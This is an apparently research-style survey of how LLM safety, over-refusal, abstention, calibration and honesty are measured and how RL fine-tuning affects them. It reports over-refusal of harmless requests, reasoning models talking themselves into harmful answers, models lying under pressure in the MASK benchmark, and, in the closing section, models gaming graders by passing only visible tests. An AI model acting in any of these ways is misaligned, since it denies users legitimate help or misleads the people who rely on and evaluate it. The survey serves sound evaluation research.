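Even graders that read the whole response can disagree about which model is safer. Latif and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge answers to SORRY-Bench, and it marked 5.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers as unsafe, compared with 5.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which applies different rules, marked 23.2% of Opus's answers and 13.1% of Qwen's as unsafe. A second grader is a useful safeguard here, as it is for answer checkers.

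Evaluators also have to decide how to count missing answers. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, often reached the length limit before finishing its reasoning, and gave a final answer to only 765 of 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, another safety benchmark. The judge marked 140 of those answers as unsafe, which is 18.3% of the answers but only 11.7% of the prompts. The lower figure counts unfinished responses as if they were refusals.

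Reasoning models can also write harmful instructions in their reasoning before refusing in the answer. Users of open models can usually read this reasoning, so Latif and colleagues graded it separately. VibeThinker-3B's reasoning was unsafe for 20.8% of the AILuminate prompts.

### Giving credit for safe help

The five-point scale gives the same grade to a bare refusal and to the advice on recognising phishing emails, although the advice could be much more useful to someone with an innocent reason for asking. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them in the reward for a safety-training method. For each harmful prompt, one language model lists safe and helpful advice related to the request. A second model uses the list to score the answer's usefulness. It also scores separately whether the response avoids harmful content, whether the reasoning assesses the risk, and whether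 the reasoning and the answer agree. A bare refusal can score well on avoiding harm but should score poorly on usefulness.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. A response to a harmful prompt scores 1 if it is safe, whether or not it is a refusal, and a response to a harmless prompt scores 1 if it is safe and not a refusal. All other responses score 0. Both schemes are training rewards, but researchers could use the same scores for evaluation. They would need a judge that can recognise partial harm, because there are more opportunities for dangerous information to appear in an answer meant to be useful.

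### The argument that RLVR preserves safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that supervised fine-tuning has this effect but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can avoid it.

Their theory starts from the usual objective, with its KL penalty weighted by β. For any one prompt, the best solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each kind of response by w = exp(g/β), where g is its chance of earning the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If s is the chance that a response is safe, the share of safe responses changes by

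Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's responses to that prompt. The paper presents the absolute value of this expression as an upper bound on the change, but its proof shows that the two are equal. In plain words, training makes the model less safe on a prompt only if the responses that earn more reward tend to be less safe. The paper's main assumption is that reward and safety are statistically independent, so that knowing how likely a response is to earn the reward tells you nothing about how likely it is to be safe. The covariance is then zero and safety stays the same.

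Suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt earn the reward and 90% of all its responses are safe. If the rewarded and unrewarded responses are equally safe, the safe share stays at 90%. But if 80% of the rewarded responses and all of the unrewarded ones are safe, then with β = 1 the rewarded share rises from 50% to 73% and the safe share falls to about 85%. With β = 0.0001, the value Cho and colleagues used for their 7-billion-parameter models, the penalty has almost no effect and the safe share falls to 80%.

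For prompts where independence fails, the paper gives a worst-case bound based on another measure of how far the model has moved. This bound can be too loose to be useful. For example, if training removed every failed response to a prompt that the model previously solved half the time, the bound would be 1, which would not rule out safety falling from 100% to zero.

The larger problem is that the theory finds the best solution for each prompt separately, although the same parameters produce the responses to all of them. Training on mathematics problems, which rarely get unsafe answers, could therefore change how the model responds to a request for a phishing email. The theory doesn't model that effect, so the case for RLVR depends on the experiments.

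### The average and the individual models

Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models and two SFT models with their starting models on five sets of prompts:

- I-BeaverTails has 1,000 harmful requests of many kinds.
- I-CoNa has 178 instructions involving hate speech.
- I-PhysicalSafety has 100 unsafe requests about physical safety.
- Q-Harm has 100 harmful questions.
- I-Controversial has 40 prompts on polarising subjects such as immigration.

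HarmBench's classifier judged the responses. The harmfulness rate, the share judged harmful, changed by an average of −0.032 after RLVR and +0.2475 after SFT, or −3.2 and +24.75 percentage points. The 95% intervals are −0.041 to −0.023 and 0.227 to 0.267. The researchers tested only for an increase and found no evidence of one after RLVR. But that test concerns the average, in which a large fall for one model can hide rises for others. The results on I-BeaverTails, by far the largest set, show that this happened:

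| Starting model | Fine-tuning | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 0.626 | 0.380 | −0.246 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 0.626 | 0.526 | −0.100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 0.143 | 0.149 | +0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 0.261 | 0.282 | +0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 0.143 | 0.171 | +0.028 |
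| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 0.099 | 0.157 | +0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 0.099 | 0.275 | +0.176 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 0.099 | 0.503 | +0.404 |

Both falls come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that gave harmful responses to most of the prompts before RLVR. The rate rose for the other four RLVR models, by 2.4 points on average when all five prompt sets are combined. Some of these rises are small enough to be noise, but the one for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is almost four standard errors. That model already refused well before RLVR, so its result is more relevant to a developer who wants to fine-tune a finished assistant.

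The improvement in the mathematics model might not come from better refusals, either. On another grader's harmfulness scale of 0 to 4, its I-BeaverTails responses averaged 2.90 before REINFORCE++ and 2.76 after, a much smaller change than the one measured with HarmBench's classifier. Cho and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so we can't tell from their results whether any of the models began to decline more harmless requests.

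The average still supports the narrower claim that none of these RLVR runs damaged refusals as much as the two SFT runs did. The fairest comparison is between the three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Across all five prompt sets, harmfulness rose by 4.0 points after RLVR, and by 15.2 and 34.3 points after the two SFT runs. But RLVR raised the model's AIME 2024 score only from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one more problem solved, while the SFT models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. RLVR may have preserved safety partly because it changed the model so little.

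### Losses in reasoning models

Other before-and-after comparisons gave mixed results. Refusals got worse in Cheng and colleagues' mathematics RL runs, and Tülu 3's safety average fell during RLVR. Latif and colleagues tested OLMo 3 at several stages of training, and the table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for some of its 7-billion-parameter versions.

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
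|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Base model after RL on mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| Base model after RL on code | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| Instruct, before its RL stage | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Instruct, after its RL stage | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, before its RL stage | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Think, after its RL stage | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Mathematics RL had no consistent effect on the base model, and code RL lowered both rates. These comparisons are confounded because the researchers prompted the base model in a different format. The reasoning version, Think, became somewhat safer during its RL stage. The changes in Instruct are hard to distinguish from noise, since two runs of one Instruct checkpoint with the same settings differed by 0.9 points on SORRY-Bench. RL on general requests, by contrast, left the base model with rates of 55.7% and 59.3%, so the effect on safety seems to depend heavily on what the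 training rewards. The study didn't test over-refusal.

Yong and Bach (2025) report much larger losses in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They tested open reasoning models on StrongREJECT and found that 60% to 95% of the answers were harmful, compared with less than 5% for the baseline models. The models' reasoning often identified a request as harmful but then justified answering it. For example, one model's reasoning about a request for a way to steal customers' credit card details from a shop suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether the prompts were safe, the models correctly classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

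Their sample includes two models whose developers used only RL, but it doesn't establish that RL caused the losses. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning began from R1-Distill, which Sun and colleagues found already gave unsafe responses to about two thirds of StrongREJECT's prompts. The other model, from Huan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, started from a base model rather than a finished assistant.

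Reasoning before answering can make a model less safe. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off. Each model's parameters stayed the same, but turning on reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the smallest increase was not quite statistically significant. Comparing a starting model that answers directly with a fine-tuned model that reasons first would therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of reasoning mode.

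### The safety tax

Developers can restore refusals with further training. After Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the SFT data of a 7-billion-parameter model, it refused more than 95% of the harmful requests without losing reasoning performance.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found a substantial downside to safety training. They trained s1.1-32B, one of the SFT models in Cho and colleagues' comparison, for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal, which has a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, or SafeChain, which has long reasoning.

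| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

The safety tax is the drop in reasoning scores caused by safety training. Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training. The model may have learned to keep its reasoning short on every kind of question. SafeChain lowered reasoning scores much less, but it was also much less effective at reducing harmful answers.

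These results come from SFT, so they don't show that safety training with RL has the same effect. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also reports that SFT on safety examples can harm reasoning, depending on the dataset, and proposes RL as an alternative. Sun and colleagues use RL on safety and reasoning tasks together. When a safety update would lower the reasoning reward, their method removes the conflicting part of the update. Average scores on five mathematics, coding and knowledge benchmarks changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points in models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The paper describes the tax as effectively eliminated, and changes this small are at least consistent with that.

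### Rewarding correct refusals

If training rewards only refusals of harmful requests, a model can earn the maximum reward by refusing everything. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewards a model for refusing harmful prompts and penalises it for refusing harmless ones. The method needs only a label marking each prompt as harmful or harmless, and a program detects refusals by searching for set phrases. The model also earns a reward for following the required format, and a bonus when a reward model scores its answer to a harmless prompt above the average for its group.

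Suppose the format reward and the refusal reward are both 1, and the model always follows the format:

| Prompt | Refuses | Complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless | 0 | 1, plus any bonus |

If half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless, a model that refuses everything averages 1, and so does one that complies with everything, apart from the bonus. A model that always chooses correctly averages 1.5 plus the bonus. The phrase search is a weakness because a safe and useful response to a harmful prompt earns nothing extra unless it contains the expected refusal.

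The AlphaAlign paper reports better refusals, less over-refusal and no loss of general ability after fewer than 200 training steps. When Sun and colleagues used AlphaAlign as a baseline on three R1-Distill models, it made all three much safer, but their average scores on general benchmarks fell by 2.0 to 9.0 points. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, so an independent comparison would be better evidence.

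Adding harmless prompts to training reduces over-refusal but does not eliminate it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites evidence that refusals learned from harmful prompts during GRPO can spill over to harmless ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) argues that RL methods that teach a model to reason about safety only partly solve over-refusal, because the reasoning often only justifies a decision the model would have made anyway.

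Sun and colleagues measured both over-refusal and safety for several safety-trained versions of R1-Distill. The over-refusal score is the average across harmless prompts from XSTest and two similar tests, and the safety score is the average across StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

| Model | Over-refusal | Safety | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 7B | 4.7 | 51.7 | 67.0 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 | 73.9 |
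| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 | 76.9 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7 | 97.1 | 51.4 |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts in training | 47.7 | 99.0 | 68.4 |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts | 22.3 | 96.1 | 85.9 |

The model with the highest safety score is a version of SAVeR² that declines almost half of the harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts to its training cut over-refusal by more than half and lowered safety by 3 points. The version trained with these prompts still declined 39% of the prompts in the hardest over-refusal test, compared with 8% for the original R1-Distill.

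The combined score is the harmonic mean of the safety rate and the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, so it is low whenever either rate is low. It gives equal weight to unsafe responses and refusals of harmless prompts. Developers of a children's tutoring app would probably weigh these errors differently from developers of a tool for security researchers, but they can do so only if researchers publish both rates.

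## How can truthfulness and abstention be measured?

A model can also fail a user whose request is harmless by presenting a guess as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

DeepSeek-V3 could have done better by giving the right date (accuracy), attaching a low probability to each date (calibration), or saying "I don't know" (abstention). Honesty is a separate matter, because a model is dishonest only if it asserts something it takes to be false, and DeepSeek-V3 may have had no better information. A model that gives very few birthdays correctly but answers "I don't know" to the rest is inaccurate, yet well calibrated and honest.

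### Getting facts right

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is the best-known test of accuracy on facts that people often get wrong. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. During its development, questions that the target model consistently got right were dropped. The paper acknowledges that a model may fail some of the remaining questions for reasons other than common misconceptions, such as unusual wording.

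The original multiple-choice format was easy to beat with test-taking tricks, so a newer version pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of these answers, such as length and the number of negative words. Without access to the questions, it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where chance is 50%. "No" is often the correct reply to a question about a misconception, so this predictability isn't purely a design fault. But if RL fine-tuning made a model more likely to choose negative answers, its score could rise without any gain in knowledge. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 pairs on which the six features are almost useless.

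Contamination is another concern. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, found 47% of TruthfulQA online.

The question-answering part of HaluEval has a much worse shortcut. Namjoo and colleagues report that its invented answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its correct ones. Their classifier ranked a random correct answer above a random invented one about 97% of the time. HaluBench, a later benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval and has the same problem.

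SimpleQA avoids such shortcuts by having the model write a short answer from memory. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the benchmark, which has 4,326 questions. GPT-4o scored below 50% on it. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so researchers can separate errors from abstentions. The paper leaves open whether models that give accurate short answers also give accurate long ones.

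In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong entries in SimpleQA's answer key and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions. At one stage they began accepting a range of values for numerical answers, which raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. They also favoured questions that leading models got wrong, so a score on the final set is weak evidence of how often a model errs in ordinary use.

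The grader can be inconsistent about what counts as an attempt. For example, one question is about how many years a character in the series *Severance* worked in a department. The answer key lists 7, and a model replied that the show never gives the number but that he had been there a very long time. When Haas and colleagues ran the original grader ten times on each of several responses like this, it often gave the same response different grades. Reported abstention rates therefore depend partly on the grader.

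*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes FACTS Parametric, a newer test of recall with questions that reflect what many users want to know. Wikipedia supports every answer, so the facts were probably in a model's training data.

Recall tests usually avoid facts that change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Some answers also changed from day to day, which a single benchmark run can't detect.

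### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, IFEval and SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know".

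They propose penalising each error by t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. An answer's expected score is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
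|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| Any, but the model says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the threshold in the instructions, and to add it to established benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests. Evaluators could then vary the threshold and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty for errors increases. Exams for people use a similar idea. For example, the AMC has used marking that discourages guessing, although the benchmark made from its problems doesn't use such marking.

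SimpleQA's usual score, F, only partly removes the incentive to guess. It is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the share of its attempts that are correct. With N questions, A attempts and C correct answers, this works out as

F = 2C / (N + A)

One more attempt adds 1 to A and, on average, p to C. F therefore rises whenever p is greater than C/(N + A), which is half of the current F. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, for an F of 56.3%. If it also guesses on the other 40, with a 30% chance of being right each time, it will get about 57 right in total, which raises F to 57.0% but increases its wrong answers from 15 to about 43.

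RLVR normally uses right-or-wrong marking as the reward, so the incentive acts on the model directly. Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a question, of which one is right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know". With rewards of 1 and 0, the abstention gets the same advantage as the wrong answers, −0.58, and becomes less likely. With the 3-point penalty for wrong answers, the rewards are 1, −3, −3 and 0. The right answer's advantage is +1.26, each wrong answer's is −0.98 and the abstention's is +0.70, so training would encourage abstaining on such a question.

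This argument gives the direction of the pressure but not the strength of its effect. A penalty also helps only if the model can usefully estimate its chance of being right.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers can ask a model to state its confidence in each answer, or calculate a confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the n answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

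ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It states 90% confidence in five of them and gets three right, a gap of 30 points. It states 50% confidence in the other five and gets two right, a gap of 10 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.20.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. If the same model stated 50% confidence for all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, because five of them are right. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Here the AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance level.

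*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the stated confidence of ordinary and reasoning models. The table compares three of these models, each with 14 billion parameters. DeepCoder is R1-Distill-Qwen-14B after further RL on programming.

| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 11.3% | 0.760 | 6.0% | 0.625 |
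| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (SFT) | 46.7% | 0.342 | 5.7% | 0.719 |
| DeepCoder-14B (RL) | 57.7% | 0.222 | 5.3% | 0.705 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that RL improves calibration beyond what SFT achieves, even in subjects the RL didn't cover. For AIME, however, the improvement in the table could come almost entirely from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is about 81% for R1-Distill and 80% for DeepCoder, so DeepCoder apparently stated about the same confidence but was right more often.

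Their 32-billion-parameter comparison is better evidence because the improvements in ECE and AUROC can't be a side effect of getting more answers right. After RL on mathematics, Skywork-32B was less accurate on AIME than the R1-Distill model it started from (51.3% against 65.7%), but its ECE fell from 0.240 to 0.183 and its AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.928.

Neither 14-billion-parameter reasoning model was well calibrated on SimpleQA. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found a similar pattern in larger commercial models, which were well calibrated on older benchmarks such as MMLU but overconfident on SimpleQA and GPQA. Good calibration in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on factual questions.

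### The hallucination tax

Abstention tests use questions to which no model should give a definite answer. SelfAware, for instance, has 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues built Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) by having the language model o3-mini remove or blur information needed to solve math problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 87% of the changes had worked. People verified the 246 problems in the SUM test set.

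They then used PPO to train four models on DeepScaleR's answerable problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Every prompt included an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer. They call abstention "refusal" and the loss of it the "hallucination tax".

After training, the models abstained on at most 2% of the SUM problems. They hadn't abstained much before training either, averaging between 0% and 20% across three sets of unanswerable questions. The paper's claim that RL could cut abstention by more than 80% refers to a relative fall from these low rates. In one of the clearer cases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8% on a set of unanswerable word problems.

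The team repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Each pair of percentages in the table lists the ordinary RL run first and the mixed run second.

| Model | Abstains on SUM | Abstains on SelfAware | Correct on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 57 → 50 |
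| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 57 → 47 |

Three of the models learned to abstain on most unanswerable problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so only when at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B's score on AMC 2023 fell by 8 points, or about three of the 40 problems. A drop of that size is uncertain for any one model, but all four models' scores fell. Losses on the larger mathematics sets were mostly 5 points or less.

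Training on mathematics also raised abstention on SelfAware, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But the models may simply have learned to say "I don't know" to any question outside mathematics. Their tests can't exclude this, because all five answerable test sets are mathematics. A model that had learned this rule would score 100% on their SelfAware test, and Qwen2.5-7B did abstain more often there than on the kind of problem it was trained on. Testing the same models on ordinary factual questions would show which explanation is right.

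Some evidence suggests that models can recognise an unanswerable problem and still fail to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on SUM with a prompt that told them to add no assumptions. The models abstained on 17% to 54% of the problems. In some failures the model invented the missing information, and in others it kept reasoning until it reached the token limit, sometimes after noting that the problem lacked information.

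The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict whether a problem was answerable. By the end of the reasoning, most were more than 80% accurate. Traces that o3-mini's editing left in the text may explain part of this accuracy, but it increased as the models reasoned, which suggests that the reasoning contributed too. When the researchers monitored the classifier's predictions and prompted the model to reconsider, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's abstention rate on SUM rose from 21% to 74%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by about 2 points.

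### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a much broader test, gave a similar result. It evaluated 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no agreed answer, and others leave out essential information. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight.

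The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for missing information, such as a weight, counts as abstaining. A small language model judges the responses, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable. The datasets also contain answerable questions, which show whether a model abstains too often.

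Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, with declines even on mathematics and science questions. That figure comes from only two models, s1.1 and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which were both trained to reason through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another model's outputs. The result is good evidence that reasoning training can damage abstention, but it doesn't show whether RL has the same effect.

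Kirichenko and colleagues provide more relevant evidence from Tülu 3 checkpoints saved at different stages of training. Abstention mostly improved during SFT and preference training, except on questions with missing context, and then fell during RLVR. This agrees with the result from Shi and colleagues, and the comparison is cleaner because the models before and after RLVR differ by only that stage of training, though the evidence still comes from a single model family.

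A third dataset, from Zeng and colleagues, helps separate the effects of SFT from those of RL. They counted how many questions each model left unattempted in SimpleQA and FreshQA, which includes questions about recent facts. Tu and colleagues use the dataset as evidence of "attempt inflation", in which a model answers more questions without knowing more. Shared questions are those that all the models of a given size attempted, and new attempts are answers to questions that the ordinary model left unanswered.

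| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy, shared questions | ECE, shared questions | Accuracy, new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (SFT) | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 | 2.4% |
| DeepCoder-14B (RL) | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT) | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 | 3.7% |
| Skywork-32B (RL) | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 | 3.2% |
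| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (RL) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 11.4% |

At 14 billion parameters, the number of unattempted questions had already fallen to 102 after SFT, and it was 103 after RL. The 32-billion-parameter models show the same pattern, so RL can't have caused the drop at either size.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started from the base version of Qwen2.5, not the Instruct version in the table, so it may never have learned to abstain. Zeng and colleagues checked this with two SFT reasoning models that did start from instruction-tuned models. Unattempted questions fell from 2,492 to 43 in one and from 1,107 to 78 in the other, so SFT on reasoning examples can evidently remove abstention. Also, a model with 102 abstentions left has few to lose, so the table doesn't show that RL would be harmless to a model that abstains often, and the Tülu 3 result suggests that it wouldn't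 be.

DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit the idea of a simple tax, because it attempted about 400 more questions than V3 but was also more accurate on the questions both attempted and much better calibrated. The fall in ECE is larger than the rise in accuracy, so R1 probably stated lower confidence as well. R1's training also included SFT stages, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of RL either. In earlier results that Zeng and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o1, also trained with RL to reason, abstained more often than GPT-4o on factual questions and was better calibrated.

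Whether R1's extra attempts are an improvement depends on the scoring. R1 got 11.4% of them right. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, each extra attempt adds 0.114 points on average. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, each extra attempt lowers the score by about 2.5 points on average.

Training that only rewards or demonstrates definite answers tends to reduce abstention, whether the method is SFT or RL. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than the phrase "hallucination tax of reinforcement finetuning" suggests. To detect reduced abstention, Tu and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate, accuracy on shared questions and a calibration measure next to every accuracy score.

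### Asserting what the model takes to be false

None of these tests distinguishes a mistake from a lie. Suppose a company's assistant model tells a customer that a product was never recalled, when it was. If the model had no information about the recall, it was wrong but not dishonest. But if it answers correctly whenever it isn't under pressure to protect the company, the false answer looks like a lie.

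*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It uses one prompt to pressure a model into saying something false and other, neutral prompts to find out what the model believes. The model counts as dishonest if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models that did well on truthfulness benchmarks lied readily under pressure.

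*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six types of pressure in MASK's more than 1,500 examples. In some, the model receives private facts and is encouraged to tell the user something else. In others, a user asks it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or write disinformation. Continuing someone's draft is less clearly lying than deceiving a customer is, because the model may be writing on the user's behalf, so developers should look at the categories separately. The comparison between larger and smaller models also doesn't show the effect of RL fine-tuning. To measure that, researchers would need to run MASK on the model before and after training. A model might also lie to obtain reward, which requires different tests.

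### Rewarding calibration and factuality

If the reward is part of the problem, researchers can change it. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which proposes reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence q along with its answer, and the reward subtracts a penalty for poor calibration:

reward = c − (q − c)²

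where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.27. Under this rule an honest guess still never scores below zero on average, so it encourages accurate confidence but not abstention. A developer who wants the model to stay silent below some threshold has to add that separately.

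Another approach is to reward factual accuracy itself. Tu and colleagues mention work on factuality-aware reinforcement learning by Li and Ng (2025), who suspect that right-or-wrong rewards push models towards definite answers even when the evidence is weak. If long answers are rewarded for the share of their claims that are true, a model can score higher by making fewer, safer claims. A response with eight true claims out of ten scores 80%, while one with only two claims, both true, scores 100%. An evaluation of such training therefore needs to measure how much the model says as well as how much of it is true.

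Checking long answers is also expensive, because a grader may have to search the web for every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of that work with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro. During RL, one set of probes flags claims that Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT has probably invented. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and other probes reward good retractions and corrections. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't raise its reward just by changing its activations. Each reward costs about a ninetieth as much as one from the original grader.

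The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the text while the model was still writing, 13 from the corrections themselves, and only 10 from the trained model's lower tendency to hallucinate. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no RL, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. The 58% figure applies to the whole system, including its probes and the best of 32 sampled corrections. Someone who downloads only the trained model should expect a reduction closer to 10%.

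## Can a suite detect a model that games its grader?

Some failures raise a model's score. RL fine-tuning makes whatever the grader accepts more likely, so reward can rise because the model solves more tasks or because it satisfies the grader without solving them. Over-optimisation of preference rewards and guessing under right-or-wrong marking are related problems. SFT normally teaches a model to cheat only if the example answers contain cheating, but RL can reinforce a cheat the model finds by itself.

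### Passing only the visible tests

Suppose a model has to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The model can see three tests, which expect "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for 2023. The evaluator also has four hidden tests, for 1900, 1996, 2028 and 2032, of which only 1900 is not a leap year.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for 2000 and 2024, "no" for everything else | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
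| "Yes" for any year divisible by 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| The full rule, with its exception for most century years | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

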